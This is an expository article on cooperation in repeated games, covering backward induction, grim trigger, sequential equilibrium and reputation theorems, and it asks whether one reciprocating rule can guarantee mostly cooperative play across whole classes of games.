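# Cooperative agent types that succeed across classes of repeated games

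## Repeated games, types and sequential equilibrium

In a repeated game, the same players play a one-round game, called the stage game, over and over, and each player sees what happened in earlier rounds. Repetition changes how people play because a move now can have consequences later. A player may cooperate in one round to keep the other cooperating in the next, or avoid cheating for fear of how the other will respond.

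Much then depends on what type of player each thinks the other might be. A player who sees even a small chance that the other always returns like for like, rather than purely maximising their own payoff, may find it worth cooperating, at least for a while. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much cooperation this doubt can produce, mostly for one game and one reciprocating rule at a time. It is much less settled whether a single rule, fixed before anyone knows which game is coming, could have the same effect across a whole class of games.

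### The prisoner's dilemma

In the standard stage game for studying cooperation, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell of the table is player 1's payoff, and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are called the temptation T = 5, the reward R = 3, the punishment P = 1 and the sucker's payoff S = 0. Any game of this shape with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each player 3.

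### A known last round

Suppose the players meet for exactly three rounds and both know it. Backward induction means working out the third round first, then the second, then the first.

Round 3 is the last, so it is played like the one-round game, and both players defect whatever has happened before. Both can foresee this in round 2, so they know their choices in that round won't affect round 3, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 1. Adding rounds doesn't help. Over a hundred rounds, each player gets 100 points, instead of the 300 each would get if both always cooperated.

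Each step of the backward induction requires the players to believe more about each other. To defect in round 3, a player only has to be rational. To defect in round 2 by this reasoning, the player must also believe that the other will be rational in round 3. To defect in round 1, the player must also believe that the other holds the same belief about them. A game of a hundred rounds requires ninety-nine such layers of belief, and a small doubt at any layer may be enough to make the argument fail.

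*ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Toronto (Osborne, 2018), shows that without some doubt of that kind, both players defect in every round of every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated dilemma, even in equilibria that rely on threats nobody would want to carry out. A player who cooperates in the last round where anybody does could gain immediately by defecting in that round and every later one instead. The player would lose nothing afterwards, because the other player was going to defect from then on anyway.

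A known last round rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in every game. Osborne adds a third action to a dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. If both players choose it they get ½ each, and if only one does, both get nothing. The stage game now has a second equilibrium, worse for both players, which they can use as a threat. They cooperate until three rounds are left and then defect, and if anybody defects early they both switch to the third action. The temptation to defect early is greatest with four rounds left, when following the plan gives 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 and defecting gives 4 + ½ + ½ + ½ = 5½.

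### An indefinite horizon

Now suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ and otherwise ends. δ is called the discount factor. It can also be interpreted as patience, the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this one's; *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (Hedges, 2018) gives both interpretations. Players no longer know in advance which round will be the last, so backward induction has no starting point.

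A strategy in a repeated game specifies a move for every possible history. Most strategies are very complicated, so the literature relies on a few simple ones. The first four below are standard in courses such as the University of Georgia's, and slides from the University of Michigan include the fifth.

- Always cooperate: cooperate in every round.
- Always defect: defect in every round.
- Tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy the other player's previous move.
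- Grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever.
- Fixed-length punishment: cooperate, but after a defection defect for a set number of rounds before returning to cooperation.
- Win-stay, lose-shift: cooperate in the first round, then repeat your last move if it earned T or R and switch if it earned P or S.

How patient must two players be for grim trigger to hold them to cooperation? A player who sticks to the rule gets R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ). A player who defects gets T once and then P for ever, worth T + δP/(1−δ). Sticking to the rule is at least as good when

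R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. It is also 0.5 in lecture notes from NYU, which use a temptation of 3, a reward of 2 and a punishment of 1. Osborne's corresponding payoffs of 4, 3 and 1 give a threshold of one third. Milder punishments require more patience. If both players defect for only two rounds after a defection and then return to cooperation, the running example requires δ + δ² ≥ 1, or a δ of at least about 0.62. A single round of punishment is not enough for any δ below 1.

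When δ is one half, the game lasts two rounds on average. Rational players can sustain cooperation in that game, but not in one that both know will last exactly a thousand rounds.

Whether grim trigger is a credible threat depends on whose defections trigger it. Suppose each player reacts only to the other's defections, and player 2 defects once. Player 1 is now supposed to punish, but player 2, who has seen no defection from player 1, will return to cooperating. If player 1 forgives, both earn 3 a round from then on. If player 1 punishes, player 1 earns 5 once and 1 a round thereafter. As Osborne shows, a patient player prefers to forgive, so the threat is not credible. It becomes credible if each player also switches to permanent defection after their own defection. Both players then expect the other to defect after any slip, and defecting is the best reply to that. A pair of strategies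 that remains a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories the strategies would not produce, is called a subgame perfect equilibrium.

### The folk theorem and its cost

Grim trigger can enforce many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. The range depends on each player's minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other player can force on them when they respond as well as possible. In the running example it is 1, because the worst the other player can do is defect, and the best response is to defect too. Payoffs at or above the minmax payoff are called individually rational.

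By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can reach almost any individually rational payoffs in equilibrium, provided that some pattern of play over time produces them. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proved a general version. Osborne states the two-player version for subgame perfect equilibrium. For any achievable pair of payoffs that gives each player more than their minmax payoff, there is a subgame perfect equilibrium with payoffs arbitrarily close to that pair when the discount factor δ is close enough to 1.

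This makes cooperation possible but outcomes hard to predict, because cooperation is not the only equilibrium. Always defecting is an equilibrium at every δ, and so are some unequal arrangements if the players are patient enough. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, consider AI agents that watch simulations of their own encounter before acting, a setting they prove equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. They point out that one agent can use grim trigger for extortion, for instance by demanding to exploit the other every tenth round. In the running example, that demand yields averages of 3.2 and 2.7. A player could even demand to exploit the other in three rounds out of five, for 4.2 against 1.2, and the victim would still do better by accepting than by getting 1 from mutual defection.

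Repeated play can leave players with low payoffs even when their interests don't conflict. In an example from Osborne, the equilibrium of the one-round game gives both players a payoff of 4, and every other outcome gives each of them less. Yet if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.71, the repeated game also has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which each player gets only 2 in every round. A player who deviates for a short-run gain triggers two rounds in which both get nothing, and a player who deviates during the punishment restarts it.

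### Types and priors

So far each player has known exactly what the other wants. Without that assumption, a firm setting its price against a rival with unknown costs has to guess the rival's payoffs, then guess what the rival guesses about its own, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, cut this regress short by supposing that a lottery gives each player a type before play begins. Players see their own type but not the other's, and they all know the odds. Not knowing the other player's payoffs then becomes much like not knowing which cards the other was dealt, and ordinary game theory can handle that. The lottery can also be pictured as drawing two players at random from a mixed population. Assuming that everyone agrees on the odds is a strong assumption, and Harsanyi also extended the theory to players whose beliefs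 do not fit a single lottery.

A rational type maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, while a behavioural type follows a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat regardless of the payoff. Harsanyi's framework covers both because, as he noted, a strategy that a player cannot use is equivalent to one that is available but always brings a terrible payoff. A tit-for-tat type is then a player for whom every other strategy brings a terrible payoff. The prior ε is the probability that the other player assigns to a given behavioural type before the first move.

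Moves reveal something about types, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let the prior on tit-for-tat be ε = 0.1, and suppose a rational type would cooperate in round 1 with probability q. After seeing cooperation, the other player's belief in tit-for-tat becomes

ε / (ε + (1−ε)q).

If q is one half, the belief rises from 0.1 to about 0.18. If rational types always cooperate in round 1, cooperation is no evidence and the belief stays at 0.1. If they never do, a single cooperative move raises it to 1. After a defection it drops to 0, since tit-for-tat never defects first. A reputation for reciprocating is valuable to a rational player because it grows slowly, if at all, and one defection destroys it.

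### Sequential equilibrium

Bayes' rule cannot determine players' beliefs after an action that no type was supposed to take, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Subgame perfection does not help either. Manea (2010) explains in *14.126 Game Theory* that when players do not know each other's types, we cannot treat the start of a later round as a separate game without specifying what they believe at that point.

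Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, therefore made beliefs part of the solution. A sequential equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player and a belief at every point where a player has to move. Each player's strategy must be optimal from every such point onwards, given the beliefs there and the others' strategies. The beliefs must also be consistent, which means they are a limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives when every player makes every possible mistake with some tiny probability, as those probabilities shrink to zero. Every finite game has at least one sequential equilibrium. Consistency requires all the players to explain an unexpected move in the same way, and Manea reports the complaint that there is no obvious reason why they should.

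In 1987, Cho and Kreps introduced a small game, with one move in each of two rounds, that shows how much can depend on such beliefs. In the version in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, player 1 is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. In round 1, player 1 orders breakfast. The strong type prefers beer and the weak type prefers quiche, and getting the preferred breakfast is worth 1. In round 2, player 2 sees the order and decides whether to start a fight, which he wants to do only if player 1 is more likely to be weak than strong. Avoiding the fight is worth 2 to player 1.

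In one sequential equilibrium, both types order beer. The order carries no information, so the bully still thinks player 1 is probably strong and leaves him alone. An order of quiche would convince the bully that player 1 is weak, and he would fight. The weak type therefore orders beer and gets 2, rather than the 1 he would get from quiche and a fight. In another equilibrium, both types order quiche, and the strong type goes without beer because the bully would think a beer drinker was weak and fight him. This belief seems perverse, but the definition of sequential equilibrium allows it. Both equilibria depend on how the bully would interpret an order that neither type places. In the second, if he took an unexpected beer as a sign of strength, the strong type would order one and get 3, so both types ordering quiche would no longer be an equilibrium.

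The same thing can happen in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose rational and tit-for-tat types are both expected to cooperate in round 1, but one player defects. If the tit-for-tat type can only play tit-for-tat, the defector must be rational. If we instead use Harsanyi's device, which allows that type other moves but gives them very low payoffs, the tit-for-tat type might also have defected by mistake, and consistency alone does not determine what the other player should conclude about the defector's type.

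We can use these tools to see how a small doubt about a player's type affects play. In another game from MIT OpenCourseWare, player 1 can stop immediately, which gives each player 4, or continue. Player 2 can then stop, which gives player 1 5 and herself 2, or continue. If she continues, a normal player 1 stops and each gets 3, but a "crazy" player 1 never stops and she loses 5. If player 2 knew that player 1 was normal, she would continue. Player 1 would expect to get only 3 and so would stop at the start.

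Now suppose she puts a probability of 0.1 on the crazy type. The normal type then has to randomise. If he always stopped at the start, she would take going on as a sign of the crazy type and stop at once to protect herself, so he could get 5 by going on. If he always went on, her belief would stay at 0.1 and she would go on too, so he would get 3 when he could have had 4. His probabilities must make her indifferent between her two moves. Going on is worth 3 to her against a normal player and −5 against a crazy one, so it matches the sure 2 when the chance of a crazy player is one in eight. By Bayes' rule, seeing him go on raises her belief from 0.1 to 0.125 if the normal type goes on with probability 7/9, whereas he would always stop if she had no doubt about him. She goes on half the time, which keeps him indifferent as well.

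David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small chance that a player is committed to tit-for-tat is enough to keep rational players cooperating for most of a long, finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Maskin later proved that small doubts of other kinds about how a player will behave can lead to almost any individually rational payoffs in a long finite game.

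## What it means for one type to succeed across a class of games

The 1982 result about tit-for-tat concerns one rule in one game. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem covers many games, but it allows a different behavioural type for each game and for each outcome the players might reach. Neither result shows that a single rule could produce cooperation in every game of a class.

### The definition

Take a class of stage games, such as all prisoner's dilemmas, and pick out a cooperative outcome in each. Two players then play one game from the class for N rounds, and both know the game and N. Player 2 is rational. Player 1 follows some fixed rule with probability ε and is otherwise rational. The rule works across the class if:

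*for every game in the class and every prior ε between 0 and 1, there is a bound K such that, for every horizon N, every sequential equilibrium has at most K rounds off the cooperative outcome.*

If the players randomise, K must limit the expected number of such rounds, both when player 1 is rational and when player 1 follows the rule.

K can vary between games and can be larger when ε is smaller, but it can't grow with N. If K = 40, a 50-round game might have only 10 cooperative rounds, but a 10,000-round game must have at least 9,960.

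In this definition, the rule is fixed before the game is chosen, so the same rule must succeed in every game in the class. This is a much stronger claim than that each game has some rule that succeeds in it, which is the kind of claim Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem makes. The findings of *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) are also of the weaker kind. The paper simulates populations of players whose strategies mutate and compete, over a wide range of payoffs. In one of its prisoner's dilemmas, mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gains 41 while the cooperator loses 40. Strategies that remember two rounds can cope even with payoffs this extreme. But evolution can settle on a different strategy in each game, so the evolutionary process succeeds across the class, while perhaps no single strategy does.

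### Weaker and stronger versions

It is far easier to satisfy a requirement that at least one equilibrium be cooperative. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* proves a very general result of this kind for agents who can use mechanisms such as contracts, in which they promise each other payments that depend on what they do. If a game has an outcome that every player strictly prefers to one of its Nash equilibria, the agents can reach that outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Worse equilibria may also exist, and the theorem does not guarantee that the agents will avoid them.

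Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, proved that in games of common interest, every equilibrium in which nobody randomises gives the players payoffs close to the best possible. In their model, players are unsure whether they face one of many fixed strategies that depend only on a limited number of recent rounds.

Whether cooperation is an equilibrium also depends on the notion of equilibrium used. In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026), each player follows grim trigger with the same probability at every point of the game, so a player who becomes less cooperative in the last round must also become less cooperative in every earlier one. Suppose a player in the running example shifts slightly away from grim trigger. A defection gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in each remaining round. Averaged over the N rounds in which the defection might happen,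 (N−1)/2 rounds remain. The losses therefore cover the gain if (N−1)/2 ≥ 1, so full cooperation is an equilibrium whenever the game has at least three rounds. In the same game, ordinary Nash equilibrium produces only defection.

We could also relax the bound K and let the number of uncooperative rounds grow with N, as long as their share tends to zero. For example, √N uncooperative rounds would be 10 in a hundred rounds and 1,000 in a million. Average payoffs approach those of full cooperation whether or not the number is bounded, so a theorem about average payoffs in the limit can't distinguish the two cases. A theorem that only puts payoffs near the cooperative level allows even more uncooperative rounds. In the running example, if two players cooperate in eight of every ten rounds and each exploits the other once, they each average 2.9, against 3 for full cooperation, even though one round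 in five is uncooperative. Theorems about reputation usually bound payoffs, but Li and Pei (2020), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, study how often a player takes each action. In their setting, one patient player with a possible reputation faces a succession of opponents who care only about the current round.

Finally, both players might be uncertain about each other's types. Two followers of the rule may then meet, so the rule has to cooperate with itself, as tit-for-tat does. A version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection does not, because two players who follow it will copy each other's first defection for ever. A rational player could get that version to cooperate by cooperating once, so it might succeed when only player 1's type is in doubt, but it would fail when both players' types are.

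### Choosing the cooperative outcome

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, which outcome counts as cooperative depends on the payoffs. If the temptation payoff in the running example were 8 instead of 5, two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 4 each, more than the 3 they get from mutual cooperation. Wang and Lin (2020) exclude such cases in *Nice Invincible Strategy for the Average-Payoff IPD* (iterated prisoner's dilemma) by requiring that 2R > T + S.

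The right benchmark depends on the game. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) specifies a cooperative equilibrium separately for each of five repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperate in every round. In Promo, they alternate. In Samaritan, the helper helps and the recipient works, but the helper stops permanently if the recipient ever shirks. A rule that works across a class has to arrive at the right benchmark for each game without a researcher choosing it.

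Three small games show where the difficulty lies. Each player chooses A or B, and player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Both A | Both B | Player 1 A, player 2 B | Player 1 B, player 2 A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Battle of the sexes | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Matching pennies | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |

In a pure coordination game, the players only want to match. Two outcomes are equally good, so it makes sense to count either as cooperative and define cooperation by its payoffs, 1 and 1, rather than by a pair of moves. When there is no uncertainty about types, the game has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random in every round and fail to match half the time, so the number of bad rounds grows with N.

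A small prior on the rule "always A" breaks the random equilibrium. Suppose the prior is 0.1. To keep player 2 willing to randomise, a rational player 1 must play A slightly less than half the time, so that the overall probability of A is one half. By Bayes' rule, each A then doubles player 2's belief that player 1 follows the rule, from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. After three A's, player 2 expects another A and plays A too. In all but very short games, a rational player 1 would therefore rather play A three times and match from then on than keep randomising. Showing that a rule works would require ruling out every bad equilibrium, not just this one.

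In the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. They could always go to player 1's favourite place, always go to player 2's, or take turns and average 1.5 each. All three arrangements are efficient, and each totals 3 a round, so adding up payoffs doesn't decide between them. Totals also depend on the units. If we measure player 1's payoffs in units a tenth the size, the two matching outcomes become 20, 1 and 10, 2, and player 1's favourite has the higher total, although the couple's preferences haven't changed.

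Multiplying the payoffs avoids this problem. If the players go to player 1's favourite a share x of the time, their average payoffs are 1 + x and 2 − x. The product (1 + x)(2 − x) is largest at x = ½, which means taking turns. Changing the units only multiplies the product by a constant, so the maximum stays at the same x. But somebody still has to decide that the product is the right thing to maximise. Taking turns also complicates the count of uncooperative rounds, because K is now the number of departures from a schedule. A complete rule must therefore specify whose favourite comes first and how to resume after a mistake.

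We could avoid the choice by counting every efficient outcome as cooperative. In the battle of the sexes, a player who always insisted on their own favourite might then count as cooperative, since their partner does best by giving in. But if two such players met, they would both get nothing in every round.

In matching pennies, player 1 wins when the choices match and player 2 wins when they differ. Whatever one player gains the other loses, so every outcome is efficient. If any efficient outcome counts as success, every rule works with K = 0. If success requires player 1 to win, no rule can work, because player 2 can always secure an average payoff of 0 by randomising. The definition is therefore useful only for games in which the players can gain by cooperating.

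The condition in the Cooperative AI Foundation's theorem is one way to pick out such games. Pure coordination meets it because matching gives each player more than the ½ they get by randomising. The battle of the sexes also meets it, since the randomised equilibrium gives each player only ⅔. Matching pennies doesn't meet it, because its only Nash equilibrium gives each player 0 and no outcome is better for both.

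### Why the rule must depend on the payoffs

A player who wants to return cooperation for cooperation has to know which move is the cooperative one for each player, and in a general game the player can learn this only from the payoffs. This applies even to tit-for-tat, which may seem to work in many games without using their payoffs because it only copies the other player's moves.

We can prove this with two versions of the running example. In the first, A means cooperate and B means defect for both players. In the second, player 2's labels are swapped, so the players cooperate when player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B. Suppose player 1's rule depends only on the moves so far and works in both versions, and that the prior on it is 0.7.

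1. Since the rule works in the second version, player 2 has a strategy that, against a follower of the rule, leads to A from player 1 and B from player 2 in all but K rounds.
2. Player 2 can make the same moves in the first version. A follower ignores the payoffs and so responds in the same way. But there the moves mean that player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects, which gives player 2 a payoff of 5 in nearly every round.
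3. Player 1 is a follower with probability 0.7, so this strategy gives player 2 an average of nearly 3.5 a round in a long game, even if a rational player 1 holds them to 0.
4. If the rule also worked in the first version, player 2 would get only about 3 a round in equilibrium. Player 2 would therefore switch to the exploiting strategy, which contradicts the assumption that the rule works there.

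So a rule for a class that includes both versions has to be a function that maps payoffs to a way of playing. Loftin and colleagues (2024) define strategies in this form in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*. In their model, two agents with private payoff types play a repeated game, and a strategy assigns a way of behaving to each type. "Type" there means what an agent wants, and the strategy determines how the agent acts on it.

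In the battle of the sexes, an agent that knows the payoffs and has correctly identified every efficient outcome must still choose which one to pursue. Leaving the decision to the partner is also a choice, because a self-interested partner will pick their own favourite. Any rule for general games therefore includes a method of selecting among efficient outcomes, whether or not its designer thought of it that way.

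Some guarantees hold for one fixed action across a whole family of payoffs. *Reputation for Playing Mixed Actions* (2020) considers a patient player who faces short-lived opponents and may be committed to a particular way of randomising. If the opponents' beliefs satisfy a certain condition, the patient player can secure nearly the payoff from this commitment, whatever the patient player's own payoff function is. The quantifiers are in the right order, since the commitment is fixed before the payoff function. However, the opponents' payoff function stays fixed, and the guaranteed payoff is low in games where the commitment itself yields a low payoff. If the condition clearly fails, in many cases there is some payoff function for which the patient player can get less than the commitment payoff, however patient they are.

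### Winning, surviving and never being outscored

A rule can do well in a repeated game without bringing about cooperation between rational players. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, and tit-for-tat won. But the winner of such a tournament depends on which programs enter. Over 100 rounds of the running example, two tit-for-tat players get 300 each, two players who always defect get 100 each, and a tit-for-tat player gets 99 against a defector's 104. If two tit-for-tat players and one defector enter, the tit-for-tat players win with totals of 399 each to the defector's 208. If one tit-for-tat player and two defectors enter, the defectors win with totals of 204 each to the tit-for-tat player's 198.

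Evolutionary stability is a different property. Roughly, a rule is stable if, once everybody follows it, a rare newcomer with another rule can't do better. Always defecting is stable against a newcomer who tries to cooperate, since nobody cooperates back. A population of defectors can therefore be stable even though each member earns only 1 point a round.

Wang and Lin study rules that are never outscored, which they call invincible. They look at average payoffs over infinitely many rounds and at rules that depend only on what happened in the previous round. Such a rule consists of four probabilities of cooperating: p₁ after mutual cooperation, p₂ after being exploited, p₃ after exploiting the other player, and p₄ after mutual defection. The players' scores differ only in rounds where one exploits the other, so an invincible player must not be exploited more often than they exploit. Wang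 and Lin prove that this holds exactly when

p₂ + p₃ ≤ 1, p₄ = 0 and p₂ ≠ 1.

Tit-for-tat, with probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 0, meets the conditions for invincibility, as do grim trigger and always defecting. So do some extortionate rules, such as the one with probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0, which keeps its user's gain over the punishment payoff at three times the other player's. Win-stay, lose-shift fails because it returns to cooperation after mutual defection, so a constant defector can exploit it every other round. Yet two players who both follow it cooperate throughout. Invincibility is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for cooperation.

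Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) come closer to the class-wide question in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*. They test a single rule, the Bayesian Reciprocator, on generated games in which every interaction is different. An agent following this rule gives weight to the other player's payoff only as far as it believes that player is cooperating in the same way. The rule does better than existing strategies in an evolutionary competition. It therefore succeeds over many games, as the definition requires, but against particular rivals rather than in every equilibrium between rational players.

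### One strategy for every patient player

Repeated games with the same stage game can differ in how long they are likely to last. The running example with a discount factor of 0.6 is strictly a different game from the one with 0.9, and the folk theorem allows different strategies in each. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, ask what happens if the same strategies must work in both. When players can see each other's moves, a pair of strategies is a Blackwell equilibrium if it is subgame perfect at every discount factor above some threshold below 1, including cases where one player is more patient than the other. The name comes from a similar criterion that David Blackwell proposed in 1962 for single-person decisions.

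Grim trigger passes this test in the running example, with a threshold of 0.5. Always defecting also passes. The concept therefore requires one strategy for a whole family of games, but it doesn't require every equilibrium to be cooperative.

Blackwell equilibrium mainly restricts randomising. A player randomises between two actions only if both are worth the same. The difference in their value is a sum d₀ + d₁δ + d₂δ² + …, where δ is the discount factor, d₀ is the difference in this round's payoff, d₁ the difference in the next round's, and so on. In a Blackwell equilibrium, this sum must be zero over a range of δ, which is possible only if every term is zero. Since d₀ must be zero, the two actions must give the same payoff in the current round. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current round, so players in a Blackwell equilibrium who see each other's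 moves never randomise.

This loses little when players observe each other perfectly. Randomising then matters mainly for punishments, since in some games the harshest punishment is unpredictable. In an example by Cavounidis and colleagues, player 2 can hold player 1 down to ½ by mixing two actions, but one of those actions always gives player 2 a higher payoff than the other. The harshest punishment that player 2 can carry out while indifferent to which action comes up leaves player 1 with ¾, and the harshest without any randomising leaves 1. Under a mild technical condition, the folk theorem still holds if the payoff from the indifferent punishment (¾ in this example) replaces the usual minmax payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma nothing changes, because the harshest punishment involves no randomising.

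More is lost when players see only a noisy public signal. Suppose two firms cooperate by restricting output, and each sees the market price but not what the other produced. The price is high with probability 0.9 if both restrict output, 0.8 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. A defection by one firm is hard to detect because it barely changes the chance of a high price. If the firms occasionally defect at random, the price becomes more informative, and in the example of Cavounidis and colleagues patient firms can then earn about 1.04 each instead of 1. But a firm is willing to randomise only if its later rewards exactly offset the immediate gain from defecting. The right size for those rewards depends on the discount factor, so no single pair of strategies can get it right for a whole range of discount factors. In almost all games with public signals and no shared random device, players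 in a Blackwell equilibrium can randomise only by playing a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

When each player sees only a private signal, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can disappear. Suppose the players' signals are independent given their moves, and every signal is possible after every move. If nobody randomises, a player can't infer from their own signal what the other has seen, and so can't tell whether the other is about to punish. The player then has no reason to act on the signal unless they are indifferent between their options. In the prisoner's dilemma, players can't be indifferent at every high discount factor, so the only Blackwell outcome is permanent defection.

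Other stage games leave more room for cooperation. Cavounidis and colleagues give the example of a hawk-dove game in which two doves get 4 each, two hawks get nothing, and a hawk who meets a dove gets 5 while the dove gets 1. Each player sees the other's move correctly nine times out of ten. The stage game has an equilibrium in which both choose hawk half the time, which makes each indifferent between the two moves. If the players play this equilibrium in even rounds, each can choose between hawk and dove based on a signal from the previous round. This threat is enough to keep both playing dove in every odd round if the discount factor is at least 0.8.

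In all these results the payoffs stay fixed while patience varies. Olivier Gossner let the payoffs vary as well, in 2020 work that Cavounidis and colleagues compare with their own. He studied incomplete penal codes, which are partial descriptions of strategies. Players fill in the gaps according to the details of their game. Complete codes typically do not exist.

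## How a small chance of a reciprocator produces mostly cooperative play

In experiments with a known last round, people often cooperate for a while and earn more than they would under backward induction. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) set out to explain this while still assuming that players are rational. They changed the standard game only by having player 2 assign a small probability to player 1 being a tit-for-tat player. Their theorem gives the kind of guarantee required by the definition above, but only for tit-for-tat and only in the prisoner's dilemma.

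### The tit-for-tat theorem

The set-up is the one defined above, with a prisoner's dilemma as the game and a probability ε that player 1 can only play tit-for-tat. Each player cares about the undiscounted sum of their own payoffs, and 2R > T + S, so taking turns exploiting each other gives both players less than mutual cooperation does.

Kreps and colleagues prove that in every sequential equilibrium, the number of rounds in which anyone defects stays below a bound that depends on ε and the payoffs but not on N. In a long game, players therefore cooperate in most rounds whichever sequential equilibrium they play, whereas the folk theorem shows only that patient players can cooperate.

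Later summaries disagree about how much the theorem covers. Schmidt (1992), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, writes that the players reach the cooperative outcome in all sequential equilibria. Weinstein and Yildiz (2012), in *Reputation without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games*, write that rational players cooperate in all but a few rounds of any sequential equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, writes that they cooperate until the last few rounds. Other accounts make that claim only for equilibria that are not Pareto-dominated, meaning that no other sequential equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other.

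Kreps and colleagues make separate claims about the number of defections and their timing. Their bound on the number holds in every sequential equilibrium, but their claim that nobody defects until near the end holds only in equilibria that are not Pareto-dominated. To prove the second claim, they take an equilibrium with an early defection and remove the defection, letting the players continue as if it had never happened. This produces a better equilibrium, but the proof doesn't rule out the original one. Player 2 might defect in round 1, for instance, because she expects a slightly worse equilibrium to follow if she cooperates.

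Whether a rule works in the sense defined earlier depends only on the number of uncooperative rounds, since K counts them wherever they fall. Schmidt and Wolitzky also describe both players as possible tit-for-tat types, whereas the original theorem requires uncertainty about only one player's type.

### A full proof with grim trigger

The proof is much shorter if the possible type plays grim trigger and everything else stays the same. That proof has four steps, each of which holds in every sequential equilibrium.

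*After the first defection, both players defect to the end.* The grim-trigger type does so by definition, whatever happens later. Rational players therefore defect too, by the usual backward induction from the last round. Player 2's beliefs about player 1's type don't matter here, because both types defect.

While both players cooperate, player 2's belief that player 1 is the reciprocator never falls below ε. The reciprocator always cooperates at this stage, so by Bayes' rule each cooperative move by player 1 either raises that belief or leaves it unchanged.

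*Player 2 does not defect first while many rounds remain.* Suppose nobody has defected and k rounds are left, counting the current one. If she defects now, she gets at most T in this round and P in each of the others:

T + (k−1)P.

Suppose she instead cooperates until player 1 defects, and defects from then on. If player 1 is the grim-trigger type, she gets kR. If he is rational, the worst he can do is defect immediately, which leaves her with S now and P afterwards. Since she believes in the type with probability at least ε, she can expect at least

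εkR + (1−ε)(S + (k−1)P).

Cooperating is therefore certainly better when

ε(k(R−P) + P − S) > T − S.

The left side grows with k, so the inequality holds whenever enough rounds are left.

*A rational player 1 imitates the type until one round before that point.* Suppose player 2 is sure to cooperate in this round and the next. If player 1 defects now, he gets T once and P thereafter. If he waits one round and then defects, he gets R, then T, and P thereafter. Waiting earns him R − P more, so defecting now cannot be optimal.

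In the running example, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition for player 2 is ε(2k + 1) > 5. If ε is 0.01 and 250 rounds are left, her expected payoff is at least 0.01 × 750 + 0.99 × 249 = 254.01 from cooperating and at most 5 + 249 = 254 from defecting. With 249 rounds left, these bounds are 252.99 for cooperating and 253 for defecting, so the proof no longer applies. A rational player 1 with 251 rounds left gets 5 + 250 = 255 by defecting at once, but 3 + 5 + 249 = 257 by waiting a round.

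| Prior ε | Player 2 surely cooperates with at least | Rational player 1 surely cooperates with at least | Bound K on uncooperative rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 rounds left | 26 rounds left | 25 |
| 0.01 | 250 rounds left | 251 rounds left | 250 |
| 0.001 | 2,500 rounds left | 2,501 rounds left | 2,500 |

The number of final rounds in which cooperation is not guaranteed does not depend on the game's length, N. With a prior of 0.01 on the reciprocator, that number is 250, so both players cooperate in at least the first 750 rounds of a 1,000-round game and the first 9,750 rounds of a 10,000-round game. The proof does not guarantee any cooperation in games of 250 rounds or fewer.

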